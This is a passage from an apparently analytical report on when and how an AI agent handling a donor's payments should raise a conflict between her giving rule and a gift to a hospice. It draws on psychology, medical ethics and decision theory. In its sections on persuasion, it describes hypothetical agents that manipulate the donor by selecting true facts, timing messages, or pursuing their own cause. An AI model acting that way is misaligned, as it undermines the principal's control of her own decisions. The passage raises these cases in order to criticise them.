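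In the first experiment, 62 people explained nine such inconsistencies. Of the classifiable explanations, 83% changed or rejected the rule and 17% rejected the fact. Many people suggested exceptions, for example that someone who copes well can concentrate despite being worried. In the second experiment, 60 other people received explanations of this kind from a "trustworthy source" and said how they would revise their beliefs. Of the classifiable revisions, 86% affected the rule or involved more than two statements. This result is less surprising than the first because the explanation already pointed to an exception.

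Unlike Horne's participants, these people knew there was a conflict, because their task was to explain or resolve it. But they could hardly decide that the new information was wrong, because Vasileiou and colleagues had designed the task so that people would accept it. Ana would be in a similar position if she had already decided to pay the hospice. She could make an exception to her rule, or argue that the money does the most good there after all. The 83% is some evidence that people in that position prefer making an exception to disputing the facts, but it doesn't measure how often they would give up the payment.

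Everyday rules also differ from moral ones. Most people know that worry only tends to affect concentration, so they can accept an exception without giving up the rule. Someone who believes that discrimination is always wrong might sooner decide that a doubtful act wasn't discrimination than accept that discrimination is sometimes fine. Horne and colleagues expect people to deny that a case falls under a principle they hold strongly, especially if they have defended it in public. Ana may do the same if she has often recommended her rule to friends.

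In a third experiment, Vasileiou and colleagues replaced each general rule with several specific statements and counted how many of them people revised. In 67% of classifiable answers, people changed more than they needed to. The simplest problems required one change, but people made 2.14 on average. Harman advises keeping revisions small, but these people often didn't. An agent that asks Ana about one gift may therefore prompt her to reconsider others that it never mentioned.

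### Why the direction differs

The studies differ in more than how people learned of the conflict. In each one, the researchers also made it hard to observe a change on one of the two sides:

| Study | How people met the conflict | What changed | What the researchers fixed or did not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horne and colleagues | Exposure | Agreement with the principle fell | The verdict, which people had already given |
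| Rokeach | Naming with interpretation | Equality and freedom rose in the ranking | The students' view of themselves |
| Barak-Corren and Bazerman | Exposure, through a forced choice | Fewer people diverted the boxcar | Any principle, since nobody stated one |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | Naming, later with an explanation | The rule, often through an exception | The new information, which people were meant to accept |

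These studies therefore cannot show whether principles or verdicts usually give way in moral conflicts. The economists' experiments are better on this point because people could revise either side. A comparable moral experiment would have people endorse a principle, judge a case that breaks it, and then choose among all five resolutions. It would also randomly assign them to exposure, naming or interpretation.

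How firmly people hold a verdict could explain part of the pattern. Nearly everyone is sure that it is wrong to kill a patient for organs, so it is easier to qualify "save the most lives" than to accept the killing. People seem less sure about diverting a boxcar, and they changed that verdict when a comparison made it hard to defend. The trolley experiments on order also fit this explanation, since the firm verdict on pushing a man influenced the weaker one on diverting a boxcar. But the researchers didn't measure how confident each person was, so they couldn't check whether people with the firmest verdicts were the least likely to change them.

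Self-image could explain Rokeach's results, because a student who kept ranking equality low had to accept an unflattering description of themselves. It might also explain Transplant, since few people want to see themselves as willing to cut up a patient. But an explanation that fits results in both directions explains little unless someone measures self-image beforehand, and Grube's experiment came closest to doing that.

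Interpretation can't be necessary for every change, because Horne's participants received none. Perhaps they didn't need any, since killing a patient is so plainly an example of "whatever means necessary" that most people could make the connection themselves. The link between a ranking of abstract words and selfishness is much less obvious, and Rokeach's students might never have made it if the experimenter hadn't.

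Ana's case is between the two. She can't find the conflict just by comparing her rule with her gift, because she doesn't know that the malaria programme would do more good. Once the agent tells her, she can work out the rest. If she is as sure about the hospice as most people are about Transplant, she will probably loosen the rule. If she is less sure, her answer may depend on whether she sees herself as someone who gives wisely or someone who repays her debts. She may well see herself as both, and if the agent adds a sentence about what the gift "shows", it would be choosing which of the two she has in mind when she replies.

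## When influence through a true statement is objectionable

An agent can influence Ana without wronging her. Suppose the agent shows her that the malaria programme would do more good with her 2,000 euros, and she moves the gift for that reason. The agent told her something true and relevant. It matters to her because of a rule she adopted herself, so the agent hasn't pressed its own values on her, and she made the final decision. If this kind of influence were wrong, it would be wrong to give anyone a reason for doing anything.

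Some philosophers have built this thought into an account of respect. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2017) argues that paternalists do wrong by disregarding a person's rational will and substituting their own judgment about what the person should pursue, or how. An agent who gives Ana a reason and waits for her reply has not substituted any judgment for hers. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, goes further and treats trying to persuade people as a way of showing them respect, because a persuader expects them to weigh reasons and to change their minds only if the reasons are good enough. Manipulators don't need their targets to weigh reasons, and are often more successful when their targets don't.

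This defence is strong, but it covers only the reason the message gives. The agent's two messages, one offering to move the gift and the other to change the rule, give Ana the same reason. If donors responded to that reason alone, they would respond the same way to both messages. Any difference comes from something else, such as a hint about what the agent thinks. That hint may be worth following, but it doesn't come from Ana's own commitments.

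An agent can also misuse good reasons. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) questions the dominant view that manipulators bypass or subvert a person's capacity to reason. An agent might want the money to go to fighting malaria and know that Ana thinks carefully about whatever she is told. It tells her about the hospice but not about the clinic that the same rule could make her abandon. Everything it says is true and Ana reasons well, but the agent manipulates her through that reasoning by choosing facts to get the answer it wants.

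### Disrespect in offering a reason

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can be disrespectful. It can count as paternalism when the speaker acts out of doubt that the other person can adequately recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on their own good, conveys that doubt, and intervenes in the other person's sphere of agency.

Whether Ana's agent distrusts her judgment depends on why it wrote. If it has compared the charities and she hasn't, it is giving her a fact she had no way of knowing, which implies nothing about her judgment. But if she read the comparison years ago, the agent could send the same words because it thinks she is too sentimental to see what follows. Whether it conveys that distrust depends more on how it behaves over time. One message conveys little, but a third after she has said no twice suggests that the agent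 thinks she didn't understand the first two.

The sphere of agency is harder to apply here because Ana hired the agent to spend this money. Where the 2,000 euros go is partly the agent's business, but what she owes her father is not. "Shall I move it?" is about a payment, while "Are you still giving because you feel guilty?" is about her grief, which she never asked the agent to help with.

Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, adds that the assessment can depend on who is speaking. Interference that would be wrong from a stranger can be acceptable when there is shared history, mutual knowledge and trust. Ana's brother could probably ask about the guilt. It also matters whether the speaker singles somebody out. An official who says that Americans need to save more money insults nobody, but a spouse who says "you need to save more" might insult their partner. An agent could therefore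 suggest to all its clients once a year that they check their regular gifts against their rules. That would be more tactful than writing to Ana alone, but she wouldn't learn anything about malaria from it.

This doesn't fully apply to Ana's case. Paternalists interfere with someone for that person's own sake, whereas moving Ana's gift would benefit people at risk of malaria. An agent that steers her for their sake isn't being paternalistic, but may still be using her to get at her money. The label fits better if the agent steers her because it wants her to be more consistent. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning that the persuader interferes with another person's inquiry for the good of their beliefs, as this agent would.

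Galley replies that Tsai's examples of paternalism depend on factors extraneous to persuasion. That may be right as a point about the concept. But every real message is sent with some motive, in some tone and at some time, so Ana's agent has to get all three right whether or not they are part of persuasion.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts Tsai's main thesis but explains it differently, holding that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. The two explanations give different results in some cases. Suppose Ana has said, "I don't want to discuss the hospice." If an agent trusts her judgment completely and tactfully raises the hospice anyway because the malaria figures have changed, the agent doesn't meet Tsai's conditions but does act against her will. The paper's explanation seems better here, because Ana can set limits on a conversation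 without having to show that anyone has insulted her.

### Putting someone else's values into words

Doctors have faced a similar problem for decades. Emanuel and Emanuel, in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), describe four ideals. A *paternalistic* doctor decides what is best and gets the patient's agreement. An *informative* doctor supplies the facts and carries out whatever the patient chooses. An *interpretive* doctor also helps patients work out their values, on the assumption that these may be half-formed and may conflict. A *deliberative* doctor argues for the values that seem most worthy. Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative ideal.

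However, they think the interpretive approach is probably justified for a patient whose values are clear but conflicting. Their example is a 65-year-old woman with leukaemia who had decided against more chemotherapy if the disease came back. It comes back a few months before her first grandchild is due, and she is torn between keeping to her decision and trying to live long enough to see the child. Like Ana, she has made a general decision that conflicts with what she wants in a particular case, but she already knows this, so her doctor doesn't have to tell her.

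Emanuel and Emanuel warn that, for lack of time and skill, doctors may "unwittingly impose their own values under the guise of articulating the patient's values". They add that patients who are overwhelmed and unsure of their views may accept the imposition too easily.

"Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship" illustrates how this might happen. A 43-year-old woman, recently divorced and back at work, has breast cancer that hasn't spread. Radiation is clearly worthwhile, but the evidence for chemotherapy is mixed. The interpretive doctor tells her that she seems to have conflicting wishes and offers a view that "fits your position". On this view, she wants to fight the cancer but also needs a healthy self-image and time outside hospital, so she should have the radiation and skip the chemotherapy. The paternalistic doctor urges chemotherapy, and the deliberative doctor recommends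 a trial of it.

The interpretive doctor could have used the same facts to describe the patient as a woman who is rebuilding her life and wants every possible year of it. That description favours chemotherapy, but the patient never hears it. Emanuel and Emanuel concede that their sample speeches may seem like caricatures, and the doctor does finish by asking "Do I understand you?" and offering to talk again in a few days. Still, a frightened patient may find it hard to tell a sympathetic doctor that he has misunderstood her. She could disagree more easily if he offered both descriptions and asked which, if either, was closer.

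Lawyers ran into the problem while trying to give clients more control. Jacobs (1997) recounts in *Client-Centered Counseling* that critics of the traditional approach complained that it made clients passive. Client-centred counselling was meant to let clients make their own choices. But in *Lawyers and Clients* (1987), the legal scholar Stephen Ellmann examined how lawyers' power can lead them to manipulate clients, including in client-centred counselling. He discussed an example of empathy from a leading textbook on the approach by David Binder and Susan Price.

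Showing empathy can be manipulative because a lawyer has to choose words for what the client feels. *Empathy and Approval*, a law review article, quotes the view that lawyers haven't communicated their understanding until they can put the client's meaning into words. If Ana says she'd feel awful about stopping the hospice gift, the agent might answer, "You're still grateful to them," or "You'd feel guilty." Both could be accurate, but gratitude sounds like a reason to keep paying and guilt like something to get over. A vague answer would avoid the slant but might leave her thinking the agent hadn't listened.

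Ellmann later returned to the subject with Dinerstein and other colleagues. Their textbook, *Lawyers and Clients*, promotes "engaged client-centered lawyering", which emphasises the client's choice while acknowledging the lawyer's effect on it. That seems the right response to the problem of empathy. A lawyer can't listen well without having some effect, so it makes more sense to examine what that effect is.

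### Counsellors who take a side on purpose

Therapists have a method for using such conflicts to change people. The psychologist William Miller introduced *motivational interviewing* in 1983 for clients who are ambivalent about changing, such as people who drink too much. For years one of its core principles was "developing discrepancy", which means drawing out the difference between what clients value and how they behave. For example, if a man says that he wants to be a reliable father but that drinking is the only way he can relax, the counsellor asks him to say more about being a father.

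Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, attribute the method's effects to two components. The relational component depends on empathy. In the technical component, the counsellor encourages *change talk*, which is clients' own arguments for changing. When clients argue for staying as they are, the counsellor responds respectfully but doesn't invite them to continue. Clients supply all the arguments, but the counsellor influences which ones they spend time on.

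That one-sidedness seems to matter. In a New Zealand trial by Sellman and colleagues (2001), people with alcohol dependence who received motivational interviewing had lower rates of heavy drinking six months later. Those who received sympathetic counselling, in which nobody tried to steer them, did no better than people who got the usual treatment. In a study of 509 heavy drinkers by Carey and colleagues (2006), motivational interviewing also reduced drinking, but a version in which participants listed the pros and cons of drinking did not. The list had reminded them of what they liked about drinking.

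Supporters of motivational interviewing are open about its direction. The US government guide *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (SAMHSA, 2019) calls resolving clients' ambivalence a key focus, and the textbook *Motivational Interviewing in the Treatment of Psychological Problems* (2025) describes the approach as honouring their autonomy. A counsellor can do both if the client came for help with drinking and wouldn't defend the drinking on reflection. With a drunk driver, it would be hard to justify taking no side. Neither justification applies to Ana's agent, because Ana hasn't asked for help to stop paying the hospice and she endorses the gift. An agent who encouraged her to talk about malaria and let the subject of her father drop would be using a technique designed for treatment on someone who isn't ill.

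Counsellors who want to stay out of the decision use a different method, *decisional balance*, which gives equal attention to the arguments on each side. Benjamin Franklin described a version in a 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley. Franklin would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, note the pros and cons as they occurred to him over three or four days, and cross out those that balanced each other until he saw which side was heavier. Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed motivational interviewing, advised in 2013 against using this method to get ambivalent people to change, but thought it suitable when a counsellor chooses to remain neutral. Somebody deciding whether to donate a kidney would be a typical case.

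Counsellors call this chosen neutrality *equipoise*. Miller, in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, says that maintaining it takes as much conscious attention to change talk as steering does. A counsellor who isn't paying attention could easily ask follow-up questions about only the pros or only the cons. In a 2006 study by LaBrie and colleagues, students listed the pros and cons of drinking, and the interviewer then asked them to expand only on their most important reasons for drinking less. They drank much less afterwards. A year earlier, Collins and Carey had found that listing pros and cons had no effect on drinking among 131 students. The studies differed in other ways, so the follow-up questions may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agent could make a balanced list one-sided by what it asks next.

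An agent can influence someone even with a carefully balanced list. In experiments by Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012), people considered the good and bad consequences of pursuing a goal. Those who were still deciding became less committed to it, while those who had already decided became more committed. If Ana is undecided about moving the gift, the list might make her less inclined to move it. If she has privately decided to keep paying, it might make her more determined to do so.

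### Whether silence is neutral

An agent that says nothing to be safe still decides where the money goes, and Ana can't argue with a decision she never hears about. Even a badly worded question would at least give her something to argue with.

Silence can also be paternalistic. A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) is doctors who withhold relevant information from patients. In one of Tsai's cases, a person doesn't tell a roommate that her abusive former boyfriend came by, for fear that she will go back to him.

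Galley discusses a similar case. David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready but keeps it to himself because he thinks she is incapable of weighing it. Galley holds that David treats her paternalistically even though he does nothing, because he distrusts her capacity to engage with his reasons and avoids trying to persuade her, on the assumption that he is the better judge of her competence. The same objection applies to an agent that says nothing because it thinks "Ana would only get upset", but not to one that says nothing because Ana asked it not to write about individual gifts.

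The best defense of staying silent is that it leaves Ana's commitments as they were. Whichever charity the agent pays, she still believes in her rule and still wants to support the hospice, though the agent has acted on only one of these. She may notice the conflict next year and resolve it in her own way. A question could lead her to give up one of those commitments, and she may not regain it, whereas she can make up for a misdirected payment. Rokeach's students still ranked equality higher more than a year after a single session about what their values supposedly meant.

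This reply is convincing for a single payment, but less so as the payments add up. If the agent says nothing and pays the hospice for ten years, it will have spent 20,000 euros against a rule that Ana believes governs all her giving. She will have a false impression of her own conduct, and may be telling friends that every euro goes where it does the most good. If the agent says nothing and follows the rule instead, she may still think she supports the hospice.

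The agent also cannot avoid naming the conflict by staying silent now and explaining later. "I paid the hospice this year, though that broke your rule" still names it, and by then she would have to undo the payment if she disagreed. The explanation would probably make her more likely to leave the agent's arrangement in place. Silence therefore protects her commitments for a while but leaves her uninformed and without control over the money. Asking her would inform her and give her that control, but it would put her commitments at risk.

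### Three tests

If asking and staying silent can both influence Ana, her agent needs some way to tell which influence is acceptable. One test is whether she would object if she learned how the agent had chosen and worded the question. She could probably accept the explanation "I raised the hospice because it's your largest gift that doesn't fit the rule," but probably not "I raised it because you sounded tired of paying them," even if the message itself was fair. The test covers the agent's motives and its selection of facts, neither of which Ana can see in the wording.

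The weakness of this test is that the influence may also change Ana's opinion of it. If the message persuades her to move the gift, she may be grateful for it, much as Savage approved of the table that had changed his mind. The agent should therefore imagine two Anas, one who moved the gift and one who kept it, and ask whether either would object. If it expects only the Ana it persuaded to approve, the message fails the test. Her reaction is also difficult to predict, but the agent can avoid some of the guesswork by including the explanation in the message.

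Another test is whether Ana could as easily have resolved the conflict the other way. Any difficulty counts against the agent only if the agent created it, as it does in both short messages by making one resolution easier to accept than the rest. If Ana finds it hard to move the gift because she is certain that she owes the hospice this money, the agent is not to blame. Galley is uneasy about persuaders who give reasons but leave no room to argue back, and a message with two buttons and no space for a reply would have that fault.

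Failing this test isn't always wrong. A motivational interviewer fails it on purpose, but a client who has asked for help with drinking has already agreed to a conversation that makes one direction easier. Ana's agent needs that kind of agreement first, and it can't assume she wants help living up to her rule just because she has one.

The last test is whether the proxy gains from one answer. Emanuel and Emanuel's deliberative doctor, after recommending a trial, adds, "I must tell you that I am not involved in the study", and explains that another specialist would take over at first. This is the easiest test to apply, because outsiders can check for a commission or a research grant without judging anyone's motives. It is also the crudest, because an agent with a commission might word its question fairly, while one with nothing to gain might be zealous about a cause such as fighting malaria.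 Emanuel and Emanuel mention a fifth, "instrumental" kind of doctor, who pursues some goal independent of the patient, such as the progress of science. They regard it as an aberration, and their examples include the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Steering a donation is trivial by comparison, but a zealous agent also treats the principal's values as an obstacle to its own goal, so the test should cover commitment to a cause as well as financial gain.

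Agents can pass two of the tests and fail the third:

| The agent | Would Ana object on learning how it chose and worded the question? | Could she as easily have gone the other way? | Does it gain from one answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns a commission from the malaria programme, tells her so, and lists all five resolutions | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Has no stake, and dashes off "Your hospice gift breaks your rule. Shall I move it?" | Probably not, since it meant nothing by it | No | No |
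| Has no stake or cause, lists all five resolutions, but raised the hospice because she sounded tired of paying | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent with the commission has done the least wrong. Ana knows about the commission and can discount what the agent says or ask somebody else, but she has no reason to be wary of the other two. The agent who wrote in haste only needs to write a better message. Rewriting wouldn't help the agent who waited until she sounded tired, because the problem is its timing, and its message may already be the best of the three.

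## When asking is worth the interruption

Even a fair message takes up Ana's time, so her agent has to decide whether to send one. The usual method is to compare the value of her answer with the burden of getting it.

### What an answer is worth

In decision theory, the *value of information* is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something first. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana would side with her rule. Without asking, it would move the 2,000 euros to the malaria programme, with a 40% chance of being wrong. If her answer were sure to be right, asking would remove that risk. But if the agent would move the money whatever she said, her answer would have no value.

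*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI assistants and traces it to work by Howard and by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. The assistant considers each answer the user might give, estimates the value of the best action after each one, and averages those values according to how likely the answers are. It then subtracts the value of the best action it could take now, and asks only if the difference is greater than the burden of the question. The decision therefore depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. In the paper's tests, guessing an animal correctly was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease correctly was worth 10, so the same improvement in the odds justified a much more burdensome question about the disease.

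On this account, a free question can't do harm. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey and Hosiasson had both anticipated this result. Roughly, a person who learns something can still do what they would have done without it, so learning can only add options. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, calls the general conclusion false and examines what the proof presupposes, including that making the observation doesn't affect the events the outcome depends on. Asking Ana about the hospice, unlike reading a thermometer, might not meet that condition.

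### Act, ask or do nothing

The standard rule for when a computer should interrupt somebody comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and offered to put appointments in the calendar. LookOut used the text of each message to estimate the probability that the user wanted an appointment, and could then create one, ask, or do nothing.

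Horvitz gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, depending on what the program does and what the user wanted. As a made-up example, suppose creating a wanted appointment is worth 1 and creating an unwanted one is worth 0. Doing nothing is worth 1 if the user wanted nothing, but 0.5 if they wanted an appointment and must create it themselves. Asking is worth 0.9 in both cases, because it gets the right result but is a small nuisance. With these values, the program does best on average by doing nothing when the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 20%, asking when it is between 20% and 90%, and creating the appointment when it is higher.

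The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.8, the program should ask only between 40% and 80%. It therefore asks a busier user fewer questions and more often decides whether to act without asking.

For Ana's agent, acting means moving the gift, and doing nothing means paying the hospice as usual. LookOut's question is unlikely to change whether somebody wants a meeting on Thursday, but the agent's question might change what Ana wants done with the 2,000 euros, and Horvitz's rule doesn't account for that effect.

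### What an interruption costs

Interruptions can raise people's stress even when they don't slow the main task. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German university students, played a personnel manager answering a backlog of email. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes, sometimes about personnel matters and sometimes about things like how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, people finished the interrupted rounds in about 20.5 minutes, compared with 22.8 for the uninterrupted one. They made no more errors, though they wrote slightly shorter emails. But they rated their stress at more than 9 on a 20-point scale when interrupted, compared with 6.9 when not, and the topic of the interruption made little difference.

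The figures from real offices look worse. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. After switching to an email alert, people took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. Those who had switched immediately took another sixteen and a half minutes to get properly back to the original task. That is about 26 minutes for one alert, or just under 20 euros of time at 45 euros an hour.

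Twenty euros probably overstates the lost time, because people did other things during those 26 minutes, some of which they had to do anyway. The alerts also weren't assigned at random, and everyone the researchers interviewed said they also broke off to check email without one. On the other hand, neither study measured how a painful question affects people. Ana can forget about hot dogs once she has answered, but a message about the hospice might keep her thinking about her father all evening.

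### When the question can change the answer

The usual comparison also needs to include the chance that the question itself leads Ana away from the answer she would have reached on reflection. The extension below is original to this report and uses fictional figures.

- **q** is the chance that her reflective resolution keeps the principle. The agent thinks this is at least as likely as not, so q is at least one half.
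- **L** is the loss if the agent follows the wrong side.
- **c** is the interruption cost.
- **s** is the chance that the question turns her answer away from her reflective resolution.

If the agent doesn't ask, it follows the principle, which is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is (1 − q)L. If it asks and does what she says, it pays c for certain and is wrong with probability s. It should therefore:

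**Ask when (1 − q)L > c + sL**

Suppose that L is 2,000 euros, c is 20 euros and s is 0.15.

| Chance that she would keep the principle (q) | Chance that the question turns her answer (s) | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss with asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 800 euros | 320 euros | Ask |
| 0.84 | 0.15 | 320 euros | 320 euros | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 200 euros | 320 euros | Don't ask |
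| 0.9 | 0 | 200 euros | 20 euros | Ask |

The last two rows differ only in s. An agent that ignored its own influence would ask in both, expecting to save Ana 180 euros, but in the first of the two, asking would cost her 120 euros.

With these figures, the agent should worry much more about how it words the question than about Ana's time. The interruption costs her 20 euros and the risk of swaying her answer costs her 300, so halving s would save her 150 euros, compared with 10 for halving the interruption cost.

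Higher stakes don't always favour asking either. A question that can't change the answer becomes worth asking once enough money is involved. But if s is greater than 1 − q, the expected loss grows faster with the stakes when the agent asks than when it doesn't. If Ana were giving away 2 million euros and the agent were 90% sure that she would keep her principle, the expected loss would be 200,000 euros if it didn't ask and 300,020 if it did.

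The same is true of repetition. Suppose the agent can ask once and apply her answer to n similar cases, such as the next n years of hospice payments. The condition becomes:

**Ask when n(1 − q − s)L > c**

Reusing the answer can make a question about a small sum worth asking. If L is only 50 euros, q is 0.6 and s is 0.15, asking saves 12.50 euros per payment before the 20-euro interruption cost, so it is worthwhile for two payments but not for one. When s exceeds 1 − q, however, the expression in brackets is negative, and a larger n makes the loss from asking worse. With q at 0.9 and s still at 0.15, the expected loss over ten payments of 2,000 euros is 2,000 euros without asking and 3,020 with it, because the agent would repeat a turned answer ten times.

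An answer also applies only to cases that really are similar. If Ana replies that the hospice is an exception, the agent knows what to do about the hospice next year but has learned little about her old school.

### Where the assumptions matter

The model assumes that both mistakes cost the same. Suppose that wrongly cutting off the hospice would cost Ana the equivalent of 3,000 euros, because she would have to explain herself to people she cares about, while wrongly paying it would cost her only 500. With q at 0.6, the expected loss is 1,200 euros for following the principle and 300 for paying the hospice. The agent should then pay the hospice if it doesn't ask, even though Ana would probably side with her rule. Asking is still slightly better, with an expected loss of 245 euros, if being asked changes the minds of 15% of people on each side.

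It also assumes that a question is equally likely to turn someone either way, which is doubtful for a message like "Shall I move it?" Suppose the message never turns anyone against the principle, but turns 40% of those who would have kept the gift. With q at 0.9, only 10% of people would have kept the gift, so the message turns 4% of everyone. The expected loss from asking falls to 100 euros, and asking is the better choice under the model. Compared with not asking, a question that leans towards what the agent would have done anyway adds no expected loss beyond the interruption, because it can only leave in place mistakes the agent would have made without it. But this is hardly a reason to send leading questions, because Ana would end up believing she had chosen something the agent had steered her towards, and the model doesn't count that as a loss.

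Nobody knows what s is in practice, and the experiments on risk and on moral conflicts didn't measure it. A wording gap of 0.20 means s is at least 0.10 for one of the two wordings. That would be enough to rule out that wording when q is 0.9, if the agent knew which one it was.

Some evidence suggests that questions can make a decision worse for other reasons. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that when AI models tried to ask about users' preferences, 29% of the attempts led to responses that suited the user less well than a generic one. An assistant could cause this without influencing anyone, by asking about the wrong things or misusing the answers.

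The model's most serious limit is its assumption that Ana has a reflective resolution. If she would never settle the conflict without the agent, or would settle it differently in different weeks, she has no such resolution for the question to turn her away from, and s, q and the idea of a "wrong side" are all undefined. The agent can measure only the wording gap, and can't calculate whether asking brings Ana closer to what she wants.

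### The reply is also an instruction

The model seems to contradict Good's result that free evidence should never do harm. With q at 0.9 and s at 0.15, asking is a bad idea even if the interruption itself has no downside.

The explanation lies in how the agent uses the reply. Suppose it asks 1,000 clients like Ana, of whom 900 would keep the principle on reflection and 100 would not, and the question changes the answers of 15% of each group. The agent receives 220 replies in favour of the gift, 135 of them from people who would have kept the principle if nobody had asked. An agent that treated the replies purely as evidence would conclude that a client who sided with the gift had probably been pushed into it, so it would still move the money in all 220 cases. Asking would then have cost each client 20 euros without changing what the agent did, as Good's result would lead one to expect.

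No decent agent would ask Ana and then overrule her reply. Her reply is evidence about what she would decide on reflection, but it is also an instruction about her own money, so overruling it treats her worse than never asking. An agent that asks therefore gives up the option of ignoring the answer, and the model's figure for asking is higher because of that commitment.

Theories of when to ask mostly leave out the user's right to decide. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user intends. Each reply changes the weights, and the assistant then takes the action that scores best on average across the list. In principle, it could act against a clear reply if all its other information favored a different action. This makes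 sense when the assistant only has to work out what the user meant by an ambiguous factual question, but less so when the decision is the user's to make.

That right can justify asking when the calculation does not. A surgeon who is 95% sure that a patient would agree to an operation still asks. The risk of confusing the patient would not justify skipping the question, because the surgeon needs the patient's permission, not just a correct prediction of the answer. Similarly, Ana's agent might be 90% sure that she would move the gift and still think that only she can end six years of payments to the people who nursed her father.

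The model could include the value of having her decide as a sum of money, v. With the figures above, the agent should ask if v is more than 120 euros, the difference between 320 and 200. Expressing this value in money is useful because it shows how much accuracy the agent would be giving up. Some people will reject this approach because they think a right to decide isn't one more benefit to weigh against an interruption. They would still need to explain why the agent needn't ask about a conflict involving five euros.

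The argument from permission is weaker if Ana has already told the agent to use its own judgment about conflicts like this one, because it then has her permission to decide without asking. The argument is also weaker if the agent asks a strongly leading question. A "yes" would still be an instruction, but the agent can't cite it as proof that the decision was Ana's if it worded the question to get that answer.

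A clear instruction can be poor evidence of what the person would think on reflection. Suppose Ana has defended the gift for years, then replies "move it" within seconds, from a train. The agent could reasonably say that it will move the money on Friday and that she can change her mind before then. If she doesn't, it should move the money.

If reflection would not resolve the conflict between her principle and her judgment, her reply is still her instruction, though it isn't evidence of a resolution. The reason to ask her is then that someone has to decide where the 2,000 euros go, and the money is hers.

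### Making the question cheaper

An agent may not need to ask if it can find the answer elsewhere. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one busy person and can each search existing records for information they lack. An agent can also submit a question, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. While it waits for Ana's answer, her agent could pay out the other 8,000 euros and reread her old letters, in case she once explained why she supports the hospice. Bose and colleagues go further and predict preferences nobody has asked about from other preferences that tend to go with them, which reduced the number of questions needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 to more than 15. But they tested this on simulated users and on matters like how detailed an explanation should be, and how other donors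 treat their hospices is weaker evidence of what Ana owes hers.

*Batching*, or asking several questions at once, saves part of the cost. Wang and colleagues assign one cost to notifying someone, another to answering, and a third to each period in which a task has to wait. Suppose that 15 of Ana's 20 euros are the cost of being interrupted and 5 the cost of replying. Five separate questions would cost her 100 euros, but five in one message would cost only 40. Batching may also raise s, because a list of five gifts that break her rule could suggest that she never really held it. It also delays the first question until the last is ready, which matters if the hospice is counting on the money in March.

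Another way is to take a reversible step first. In one of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, the simulated user could correct the assistant after it had answered, and REVOIR often calculated that asking beforehand had no advantage over answering and waiting to be corrected. Horvitz recommends "doing less" when a program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Ana's agent could pay the hospice 500 euros now and hold the other 1,500 until her next review, since it can still send that money anywhere.

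A full payment is harder to reverse, and Ana can correct only what she notices. The agent could write, "I've moved the hospice money, but I can reverse it until the 30th." This takes less of her time than an open question, but it makes one resolution the default, so it is more likely to influence her answer.

The agent can also wait for a natural pause. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a 2004 experiment in which Adamczyk and Bailey found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task. People seem to look for such pauses themselves. Iqbal and Horvitz's participants normally finished a paragraph about once every 77 seconds, but they did so more than ten times as often between receiving an alert and switching to it. Horvitz had LookOut wait before offering help, and wait longer after a long email than after a short one.

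The least disruptive time to ask Ana is January, when she reviews her giving for the year. But that is also when she is most likely to side with her rule, so asking then would favor the rule. It would be fairer to let her choose when to be asked.

She could do that by agreeing in advance which conflicts she wants to hear about, and when. LookOut's users could set the two probability thresholds that determined how sure the program had to be before it asked or acted. People may need some practice before they know what they want. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, studied software that asks users how they would like its screens to look. Responses to being asked varied more between people than between tasks, and over three days of use, people developed more consistent preferences about how the software should ask. Only 12 people took part in the first study and three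 in the second, so this is only a hint that such preferences become stable.

The agent should ask Ana which conflicts she wants to hear about before it has a particular one in mind, because "Do you want to hear about problems with the hospice gift?" already tells her that there is one. Ana might say, "Ask me each January about anything over 1,000 euros, and below that follow the rule." The agent would then have to ask about the hospice gift, whatever the model recommends. When her old school writes to ask for its 500 euros, the agent can refuse without asking her, because she has already told it to follow the rule.

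## Clarifying questions from AI assistants, and wordings that lean less

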